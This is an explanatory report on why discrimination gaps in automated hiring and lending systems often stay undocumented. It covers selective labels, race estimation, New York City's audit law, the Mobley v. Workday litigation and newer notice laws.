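The sharpest disagreement is between Karvonen and Marks, who found 12-point gaps, and Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which confirmed no gap. The studies differed in both prompts and models: the first used realistic prompts on models from 2024 and 2025, and the second used bare prompts on models from 2026. The newer models may be fairer, or they may also develop gaps when someone adds a page about the company's culture to the prompt. Neither study tested the newer models with that kind of prompt.

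## Why a gap stays out of sight once the system is in use

Once a system is in use, its deployer builds up a record of decisions about real people, which testers lacked before release. This record should help reveal gaps, but an employer, for example, would also need to know how good the rejected applicants were, which group each applicant belonged to, and when the model changed. Most employers have little of this information.

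### Nobody sees how the rejected would have done

The made-up hiring system from earlier had 1,000 applicants in each group and selected 500 people from A (400 of them qualified) and 400 from B (300 qualified). If the employer hires them all and reviews their work a year later, it finds that 80% of the hires from A and 75% from B are qualified.

The system rejected 40% of the qualified people in B and only 20% of those in A. It hired 100 unqualified people from each group, but they make up a larger share of B's hires because the system rejected so many qualified people from B. A manager who saw only those shares would probably think the system had been slightly lenient towards B, and might even want to raise the bar for that group.

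Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The outcome, or "label", is visible only for the people the system selected. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the numbers of qualified people among the rejected, the shares of qualified people whom the system turned away are

$$\frac{r_A}{400+r_A} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r_B}{300+r_B}$$

In fact, 100 of the people rejected from A and 200 of those rejected from B were qualified, so the employer rejected 20% of the qualified people in A and 40% in B. If only 25 of the rejected people in B had been qualified, B's share would be under 8% and the gap would favour B, yet the employer would have exactly the same records. It knows that it rejected 500 people from A and 600 from B, but not how many of them were qualified. The gap could therefore be anything from 56 percentage points against A to 67 points against B.

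The impact ratio doesn't have this problem because it uses only decisions and group membership. For measures that depend on outcomes, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls comparing only the accepted people the naive approach, and considers using a model to predict the outcomes the others would have had. Lenders often do something similar, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls "reject inference".

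These predictions are based on accepted applicants with similar records, so they are only as accurate as those records. If a language model scores applicants from B too low because of how they write, an applicant from B with a score of 3 may be a better candidate than one from A with the same score. A prediction based on the scores would repeat the mistake.

The problem also occurs in medicine, credit and child welfare, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024). It is sometimes less severe there than in hiring, because an untested patient still either has the disease or doesn't, and another doctor may find out later. A rejected applicant never does the job, so there is no performance to measure.

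Employers' records can also pass the error on to the next system. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) points out that a hiring dataset may contain full information only about people who got the job. A new model trained on the records in the example would learn that people from B do slightly worse.

Some people never apply, so they are missing even from the list of rejections. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a firm with such a bad reputation that women know not to apply. Comparing the firm's hires with its applicants could make it look fair.

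### Missing group data

An employer or lender can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), part of its manual for bank examiners, lists exceptions for required monitoring and for a "self-test", in which a lender checks its own compliance. Although the ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate deliberately, it also makes accidental discrimination harder for the lender to notice.

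In *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors described how US lenders look for discrimination. Outside mortgages, lenders generally have no self-reported data on race, although the self-test exception allows them to collect it. One reason may be that collecting the data obliges them to test for discrimination. Another is that regulators have accepted guesses about race instead.

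#### Guessing race from a name and address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

$$P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname, place}) = \frac{P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname})\,P(\text{place}\mid\text{race})}{\sum_r P(r\mid\text{surname})\,P(\text{place}\mid r)}$$

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in her neighbourhood. The formula then gives a 75% chance that she is Black.

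Wrong guesses about people's groups can hide a gap. In the hiring example, the system selected 50% of A and 40% of B. If an analyst mislabels a random fifth of each group as the other, the people labelled B include 800 from B and 200 from A. Their selection rate is 42%, compared with 48% for those labelled A. The measured impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.875, and the measured error-rate gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. With two equal groups and a share $e$ of each mislabelled at random, any measured difference in rates is the true difference multiplied by $1-2e$.

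Real mistakes are unlikely to be random. The method will tend to miss Black people who live in mostly White neighbourhoods, and they may have higher incomes than other Black applicants. Suppose the analyst labels everyone in A correctly but mislabels 200 people from B as A. The system selected 60% of those 200 and 35% of the other 800, so B's true rate is still 40%. The measured rates are now 35% for B and 51.7% for A, a ratio of 0.68. Guessing race can therefore make the same gap look smaller or much larger than it is, and the analyst needs some self-reported data to tell which has happened.

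BISG also can't estimate disability. An interviewee told Black and colleagues that disability data was "much, much more difficult" to collect. Lenders mostly tested for differences by race and sex, although the law protects other groups too. An engineer said firms had little interest in going further because regulators accepted what they already did.

#### Applicants who don't say

Employers can usually ask applicants about race and sex, but many people decline to answer. The screening company pymetrics had no recorded race for about 60% of its applicants. If people who expect discrimination are more likely to leave the question blank, a ratio based on those who answered may not hold for the rest. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends trying to collect more demographic data and documenting patterns in what is missing.

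#### European limits

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information, including ethnicity and health, for good reasons. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* notes that merely storing such data threatens privacy, and that organisations could abuse an exception meant for fairness testing.

The EU's AI Act originally made such an exception for developers but not for deployers. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended it to deployers when the data are strictly necessary, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers of high-risk systems must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also keep the information from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The law firm adds that deployers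 face conditions too, and that the amendment creates no general duty to look for bias.

An organisation can measure a counterfactual gap with invented applications, so it has a stronger case for using sensitive data when it wants to measure errors on real applicants. The deletion rule protects those applicants, but repeating the test on a later version of the system may require collecting the data again.

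### What the developer, the deployer and the applicant can see

Even when all the information exists, different parties usually hold it. A developer can run any test on its model but rarely learns what happened to the applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, observe that a model's data may show who ranked highly, but not who received an offer or accepted it. Both work for a company that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in broader audits, but the observation is hard to dispute.

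Madaio and colleagues interviewed a team working on résumé software. Its product manager said the hardest fairness problem was getting data that resembled the setting where customers used the tool. Because of existing agreements with those customers, the team would have had to substantially change its engineering or its data-sharing policies to collect information about group membership.

The deployer has the opposite problem. An employer knows whom it interviewed and hired, but may know almost nothing about the model's training or the tests it passed. The company that sold the tool may not know either if it built the tool on another company's model. The amended AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access. DLA Piper suggests that companies also agree on who controls updates and who has the right to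 audit.

Vendors have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but auditors can find some gaps without seeing inside a model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. They call this black-box access. It reveals neither the code nor the training data, but it is enough for a correspondence audit. It can't show how the employer uses the scores. For that, auditors normally depend on records from the company they are auditing, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino warn that auditors have few safeguards against dishonest reporting.

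Knowledge of a gap can also be divided within a single organisation. Many lenders keep model builders away from data on race so that nobody can accuse the lender of using it in decisions. At some firms, the builders can't see the results of bias tests either. An engineer told Black and colleagues that builders "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong. Another lender gave its builders a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, because repeated runs might reveal information about race.

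The applicant has the least information about how the system treats different groups. A US lender that refuses her credit must give her specific reasons or tell her how to get them, and the FDIC's manual says that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. But the lender has to explain only its decision about her. To see a gap, she would have to know how the lender treated similar applicants from another group.

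Even complete figures might not show whether the gap caused a particular applicant's rejection. In the hiring example, the system rejected 200 qualified people from B, but it would still have rejected 100 of them if it had treated B as well as A. A rejected, qualified applicant from B who knew these figures could conclude only that there was about an even chance that she was rejected because of the gap.

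### Updates

A test applies only to the version tested, and a vendor may replace the model behind a tool several times while an employer is using it. Gao and colleagues compared OpenAI's models from different years and found that the racial gap changed direction between 2023 and 2024. A recruiter can also make an earlier test unreliable by editing the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that the size of a gap varied even with the wording of the instruction not to discriminate.

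Updates make the selective labels problem worse. If an employer needs a year to judge a new hire, its evidence about the model is always at least a year old, and the vendor may have retired that version by then. The employer could combine several years of records to get a large enough sample, but this mixes versions. If one version selects group A four percentage points more often and the next selects group B four points more often, a sample with equal numbers of decisions from each version would show no gap.

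### When practitioners find out

The best survey evidence on when teams discover gaps is old. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) reports interviews with practitioners and a survey of 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. About half (51%) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious fairness problems only after release. An image-classification engineer said a team learns of a problem "if someone raises hell online".

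That method depends on users noticing mistakes. People complained when software got celebrities' names wrong because anyone could see the error. A rejected job applicant sees no mistake to complain about, so hiring teams may hear about even fewer of their systems' problems.

Of the survey respondents who were asked, 49% said their team had already found a possible fairness problem. Of those whose teams had found none, 80% suspected they had missed one. The 80% figure is based on belief rather than measurement, and it comes from only about 85 people. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and people who worry about fairness may have been more willing to reply.

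In later interviews, Madaio and colleagues found that teams had little time for this work. The researchers held two workshops with each of seven teams, two to six weeks apart, and encouraged the teams to continue planning their fairness tests in between. None had discussed the subject again by the second workshop. A member of one team also complained that the company judged features by how much people used them, which doesn't show whether a feature works equally well for everyone.

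US lenders are more systematic. Every lender in Black and colleagues' study had a fair-lending team, and most expected to test a risky model for discrimination, mainly because government examiners regularly inspected them, often when no customer had complained. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". Another said that testing when no law requires it can add to a firm's legal risk.

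Some of these tests can still miss a gap. One lender compared a model's predicted default rates for each group with past default rates, and considered the model low risk if it did not widen the differences. But only people who got loans can default on them, so the comparison leaves out everyone the lender wrongly refused. Another firm often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data.

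When lenders do find a gap, outsiders may never hear about it, because examiners and lenders keep their discussions confidential. Black and colleagues note that this confidentiality encourages firms to be candid, but it also prevents researchers from learning what the examiners found. The gap is then known but undocumented, as was a gap in the UK police's face search software for more than a year.

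The pressure to test has since weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed the test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). In May it stopped requiring lenders to report why they refused small businesses. The CFPB argues that the changes follow the statute and reduce costs that could make credit scarcer. According to Black and colleagues, courts have consistently read the statute itself as covering discriminatory effects. In October, two organisations sued over the April changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

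### Perhaps there is nothing to find

Some systems may have no documented gap because the gap is tiny or doesn't exist, so it would be wrong to assume that every untested system is biased. Several careful tests of recent models support this view. Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap by race or sex in hiring, lending or medical triage, and Young and Matthews found none in pain treatment. Developers have also tried to train discrimination out of their models.

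People can make reassuring results sound stronger when they repeat them. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites Gaebler and colleagues as finding insignificant differences by race and gender in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3, and credits the developers' efforts to reduce bias. But Gaebler and colleagues reported moderate differences across the eight models in their Texas study.

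How much a lack of findings should reassure anyone depends on whether somebody looked, and how well. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{gap}\mid\text{none found})}{P(\text{no gap}\mid\text{none found})} = \frac{P(\text{gap})}{P(\text{no gap})} \times \frac{P(\text{none found}\mid\text{gap})}{P(\text{none found}\mid\text{no gap})}$$

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a gap. If nobody has tested the system, nobody will have found a gap whether or not one exists, so the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Now suppose a test that would detect a real gap 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time finds nothing. The fraction is 0.20 divided by 0.95, and the probability of a gap falls to about 17%. If the sample were so small that the test would detect a real gap only 10% of the time, the probability would fall only to about 49%.

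A company's silence is harder to interpret. A vendor with a clean result has a commercial reason to publish it, so a silent vendor may have found a gap or may not have looked. But a vendor with a fair system may also be silent, because its lawyers may have advised against testing. Few employers publish the audits that New York City's law requires, so a missing audit is weak evidence about any one employer.

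Who bears the burden of proof also matters. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a system is fair, whoever suspects a gap must prove it, and an untested system passes by default. If the law presumes that the system is unfair, the deployer must show that any gap is smaller than an agreed limit, and a small test that found no significant difference would not be enough.

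To show that a gap is small, a deployer would need an estimate precise enough to rule out a large one. The estimate would have to come from the model version, prompt and threshold in use. For a gap in error rates, the deployer would also have to learn how some of the rejected people would have done, for example by letting a small random sample of them through to the next stage.

Researchers tend to examine systems they already suspect, so finding out how common gaps are across the market requires different evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small percentage of audited systems. If regulators drew a random sample from all systems in use, including those nobody had complained about or audited, the results would apply to the rest. If 6% of systems had a gap above the limit, and the examinations were good enough to detect it, a sample of 50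 would contain at least one such system more than 95% of the time. Finding none would be strong evidence that large gaps are uncommon, and finding five would suggest that about one system in ten has a large gap.

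## How gaps come to be documented: required audits, lawsuits and notice laws

A gap in a system an employer already uses usually becomes public only when someone compels the employer or its supplier to reveal it, whereas researchers can publish their own test results freely. In hiring, most of that pressure has so far come from a New York City audit law and a few lawsuits. Newer laws mostly require notifying people when software helps make decisions about them, rather than disclosing gaps.

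### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial decision software. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

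*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes what the auditor has to calculate. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports the share selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the sample median. In both cases the auditor must also report the impact ratios.

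The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant's lawyer might then cite the audit in a discrimination suit. The law also doesn't require audits to report figures for age, disability or pregnancy, or to measure error-rate gaps or counterfactual gaps.

The law also applies only if the employer relies solely on a "simplified output" such as a score or ranking, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same model can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The law may well not cover a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant for a recruiter to read, with no score attached.

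#### Few employers have published anything

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports for 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants for 13 (3%).

The 95% figure is not necessarily the share of these employers that broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs didn't count. Others may have sent notices by email, posted an audit where the students didn't find it, or kept a bad result to themselves. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

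Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, published up to early November 2024. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers erased old results by posting each new audit at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they excluded it.

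Employers have little reason to audit their hiring tools and disclose the results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and an employer that has never run an audit has no damaging figures to disclose. Job applicants can't sue under the law, and the city department that enforces it relies on complaints from people who seldom know whether a covered tool assessed them.

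In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its law on AI hiring tools. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations. These were not proven breaches, but the difference suggests that the city's reviews missed a lot. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city department responsible handled complaints. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

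#### How a published ratio can miss a gap

Wright and colleagues' sample of 13 audit reports contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8, which looks reassuring. But employers with good results have more reason to publish, so these figures can't represent the tools in use across the city. The impact ratio also has weaknesses as a measure.

For a scoring tool, the law compares how many people in each group score above the median. Employers with many applicants usually interview far fewer than half of them. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and B's average is $d$ standard deviations lower. The median of the whole sample then lies halfway between the two averages, and the published ratio is

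$$\frac{\Phi(-d/2)}{\Phi(d/2)}$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. This ratio equals 0.8 when $d$ is about 0.28. The same scores give very different ratios at other thresholds:

| Whom the employer advances | Share of A | Share of B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above the median, as in the audit | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.80 |
| Those who reach the score of A's top 10% | 10% | 5.9% | 0.59 |
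| Those who reach the score of A's top 1% | 1% | 0.46% | 0.46 |

The tool's published figure passes the four-fifths rule, but an employer that interviews only the very best scorers selects people from B at less than half the rate of people from A. The published figure can also overstate the gap. If the employer rejected only the lowest-scoring tenth of A, the real ratio would be about 0.94.

Missing data can also hide a gap. Suppose 300 applicants from each group state their race, and the tool selects 150 from group A and 135 from group B, a ratio of 0.90. Another 400 leave the question blank. If 200 of them belong to each group, and the tool selects 120 from A and 70 from B, the full totals are 270 out of 500 and 205 out of 500, a ratio of 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools in the published audits could often be violating the four-fifths rule after accounting for people with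 no recorded group. In Wright and colleagues' sample, a fifth of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

Gerchick and colleagues also criticise audits that use test data instead of data from real applicants, and audits that combine data so that readers can't separate it. Combined data can show a good overall ratio even when the ratios for particular jobs are bad, as in the pymetrics records.

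Under this law, the auditor and the employer learn of a gap first, and applicants learn of it when the employer posts the audit summary. The first audit must happen before the employer uses the tool, so it can't include the employer's own results with that tool. An employer may have used the tool for up to a year before an audit covers its own applicants' results.

### Mobley v. Workday

Someone who suspects a gap can also sue, and a court can then order the defendant to hand over evidence. The most important American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells employers software for managing hiring and says more than 11,500 organisations use its products.

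Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's screening features and been rejected every time. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it.

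In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She found it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. She cited the number of rejections, his statement that some came outside business hours and within an hour of his application, and his allegation that Workday trained its software on biased data. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that its allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the software was biased.

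#### What a hundred rejections can show

The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness as saying that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, independently of the others, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. For people applying for very competitive jobs, the chance might be 2% per application, and about 13% of them would be rejected 100 times in a row.

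Mobley's record therefore justifies an investigation but can't establish a disparity. The same is true of his résumé, which lists Morehouse, a historically Black college. His lawyers argue that software could infer his race from that listing. In the experiments by Karvonen and Marks, however, models favoured candidates from Morehouse and Howard. A cue can reveal someone's race without showing whether a particular tool will favour or disfavour them. To establish a disparity, the plaintiffs need figures on how whole groups of applicants fared.

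#### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. Workday had argued that it makes no recommendations about anyone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) notes that Workday's own website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". Lin reasoned that a screening system with a worse effect on older people would put all of them at a disadvantage, however much weight each employer gave its scores. She applied a lenient standard and left Workday free to contest the grouping after the parties exchanged evidence. In July she extended the group to people assessed by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024.

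The case gained three more plaintiffs in 2026, along with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In March, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination statute, as HR Dive reports. Workday had argued that only existing employees can bring such claims. In July, the judge refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

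Lin's ruling of 22 June may matter most for other suppliers. Workday argued that California's law couldn't cover people outside the state who were applying for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and she treated that as conduct within the state. She also held that a supplier can be directly liable for its own part in screening, even if the employer isn't liable. New York's audit law, by contrast, places its duties on employers, who often can't inspect the tools they rent.

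Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the judge dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. She kept a disability claim alleging that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave.

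#### The evidence the plaintiffs asked for

To prove disparate impact here, the plaintiffs must show that a specific practice caused one group to do significantly worse. They have tried to get evidence from several places, with limited success.

The plaintiffs first asked for the group data Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday said that no such data existed, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a discovery order from the same court. Workday had still tested Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed features, for bias. Some bias tests, such as swapping names, don't require recorded group data. The plaintiffs then asked for the test results, the code and the underlying data.

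Beeler refused in May 2026 because attorney-client privilege covered the material. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a firm that defends employers, explains her reasoning. Facts aren't privileged just because a lawyer knows them, but Workday's lawyers had chosen which data to test so they could give the company legal advice, and those choices could reveal their thinking. The plaintiffs objected that Workday had advertised its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler answered that Workday had not given up the privilege by mentioning the tests outside court. Lin upheld her decision in June.

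Workday's lawyers therefore know what the tests found, but the applicants don't. The tests may have found no bias. Workday's *Demystifying AI in Hiring* says that the company's tools don't consider race, age or disability, and that there is "no evidence" its technology harms protected groups. Ignoring those traits doesn't rule out bias, because other details can reveal a person's group. The test results might settle the matter, but Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that relies on favourable results in court risks having to disclose the data behind them.

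The plaintiffs also wanted the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler held that Workday didn't legally control those records. Under the contract, the customer owns them (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs had already sent demands to some of the employers, and some had told them to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Beeler urged the parties to find a solution together.

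She did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. These reports may show that Workday had reason to notice a disparity, but they are a poor way to measure one. The standard report counts employees by race, sex and type of job, but not by age or disability. The makeup of a company's workforce also depends on many things besides its screening software.

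#### The dispute over group claims

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent whole classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the people in the age group, and that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

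Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That is a good argument against blaming the feature for any one person's failure to find work, since it can't have caused rejections at employers that didn't use it. It is a much weaker argument that the feature didn't widen the gap between groups. Most applications fail at any employer, so two employers could both reject the same plaintiff while treating older applicants as a group very differently.

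Employers can turn the features on and off, so comparing outcomes before and after a switch could provide much better evidence. Suppose applicants over 40 reached the interview stage at 0.85 times the rate of younger applicants before an employer turned on a feature, and at 0.70 times afterwards. If the jobs and applicants had stayed much the same, and similar employers without the feature showed no such drop, the feature would be the likely cause. This comparison requires applicants' ages and a record of whom the tool scored.

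Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. After almost four years, the case has changed the law on who can be sued but has not documented a gap between groups.

#### Are these tools language models?

The three disputed Workday features probably don't all use language models, and the public evidence doesn't establish that any of them does. Workday's *Candidate Skills Match* (2023), a page of its manual, says the feature uses "machine learning algorithms" to compare the skills in an application with those in a job description. The feature rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore. Spotlight rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants for new openings. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them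 on different data.

"LLM bias-testing" is the Houston Harbaugh newsletter's own description. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the court mostly wrote about Workday's "AI recommendation system" without defining the term. Workday advertises large language models as part of its platform, but the advertisement doesn't link them to the disputed features. *Mobley* is therefore better treated as a case about automated screening. Its legal rulings would probably also apply to a language model doing the same job.

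According to the manual, when the software can't calculate a match, which can happen if the application isn't in English or the file format is unsupported, it may show either "Unable to Score" or "Low". A recruiter who sees "Low" might assume the candidate is poor when the software failed to read the application. The page dates from 2023, and Workday may have changed the feature since.

### Laws that require notice

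Someone has to suspect a system before suing over it. Mobley inferred from the speed of his rejections that a machine had made them. New laws in several places would require that applicants be told when a machine is used, but most of these laws require little or no bias testing.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The legislature postponed the act, then repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes a different approach and applies from 1 January 2027. California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply to businesses from the same day.

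| | Bias testing | Notice | Explanation and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Yearly assessment of each system, including its risk of discrimination | Before the decision | Reasons for an unfavourable decision, correction of wrong data, human review where technically feasible |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (January 2027) | No general duty | When the person deals with the system | An explanation after an unfavourable decision, correction of wrong data, human review where commercially reasonable |
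| California's privacy rules (January 2027) | A risk assessment, with no duty to publish group results | Before use | An explanation on request, and a right to opt out, with exceptions that include offering a human appeal |
| EU AI Act, for hiring, credit and public benefits (December 2027) | Developers must examine their data for possible bias | Deployers must tell the person | An explanation of the system's role in the decision |

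Colorado's repealed act would also have required a deployer that discovered its system had discriminated to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days, even if it had found the gap privately. The new law dropped that requirement. A person refused a job or a loan now learns something about their own case, but no one has to tell them how the system treated other people.

California's privacy rules cover only software that replaces human decision-making or comes close to it, so an employer whose recruiters genuinely review each recommendation can fall outside them. The state's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, are broader. They don't require employers to test for bias, but they make testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination claim. An employer that has never looked for a gap may find that harder to defend, which gives employers a reason to test, the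 opposite of the incentive under New York's law.

In Illinois, amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It also widened access to sensitive data for bias checks. The act will give regulators access to developers' technical documents, so a European regulator could learn of a gap that the public never sees. Until the duties apply, applicants depend mainly on existing discrimination and data protection law.

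A notice can't reveal a gap by itself, but it could help a later case. Workday's main objection to the age group is that nobody can show which of its 15,000 members the software assessed. If employers had to notify each person at the time and keep a record of the notice, those records would show who was assessed.

### The federal retreat

In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting the theory behind *Mobley*, arguing that companies like Workday can fall under the discrimination statutes. A year later, a presidential order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement as low a priority as the law allowed. The EEOC then moved to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the EEOC guidelines and the changes to consumer lending rules were further moves away from disparate-impact enforcement.

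The administration has also opposed state rules. In a December 2025 order, the president set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's original act by name.

Private plaintiffs can still sue, as Mobley has. But a federal agency can investigate an employer before any applicant has built a case, and it can demand records that an individual would struggle to obtain. Federal agencies have mostly stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, so documenting gaps now depends more on people who must work out that software rejected them, find a lawyer, and fight over whose data it is.

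### Should testing be mandatory?

Companies rarely publish bias tests voluntarily, which is the starting point of the case for requiring them. An employer that looks for a gap takes on a legal risk that its competitor avoids by not looking, and requiring everyone to test removes that disadvantage. Most US lenders test their riskier models mainly because government examiners will ask, which shows that requirements can work.

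The *Mobley* ruling strengthens this argument. Law firms now advise companies to have their lawyers design bias tests so that the results stay privileged. According to Houston Harbaugh's newsletter, privilege would probably not cover a test done to satisfy a regulator, because the test's purpose would not be legal advice. A duty to test could therefore lead to the disclosure of some results that would otherwise stay confidential.

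Opponents of required audits can point to New York, where the law has produced few audits, and those use a measure that can miss large gaps. A weak audit may be worse than none if it certifies a biased tool. Gerchick and colleagues describe "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to look responsible, and "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks whichever data or model gives the best figures. The employer also pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again.

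A second objection is that publishing a ratio encourages employers to improve it by choosing people for their race or sex. The Justice Department has made a similar objection to disparate-impact liability. This is a serious objection to a rule based only on selection rates, but a weaker one to a correspondence audit, because an employer whose tool gives the same answer regardless of the applicant's name can't improve its result by treating people differently.

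Compulsory software audits also don't cover human recruiters. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires an employer to publish how its staff treat different groups. If testing is expensive or embarrassing, some employers may go back to unaided human judgement, which correspondence experiments have repeatedly found to disadvantage Black applicants. Applicants could then be worse off without anyone having measured it.

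New York's experience is stronger evidence against the design of its law than against compulsory testing. Employers largely decide whether the law covers them, and the city has seldom checked. A law that listed the covered uses, required a test at the threshold each employer applies, and put every result in one public collection would avoid several of the faults researchers found. Testing would still cost money, and the impact ratio for an employer with a few dozen applicants a year would be mostly noise. The developer is better placed to test in that case, because it can run thousands of invented applications or combine many customers' records.

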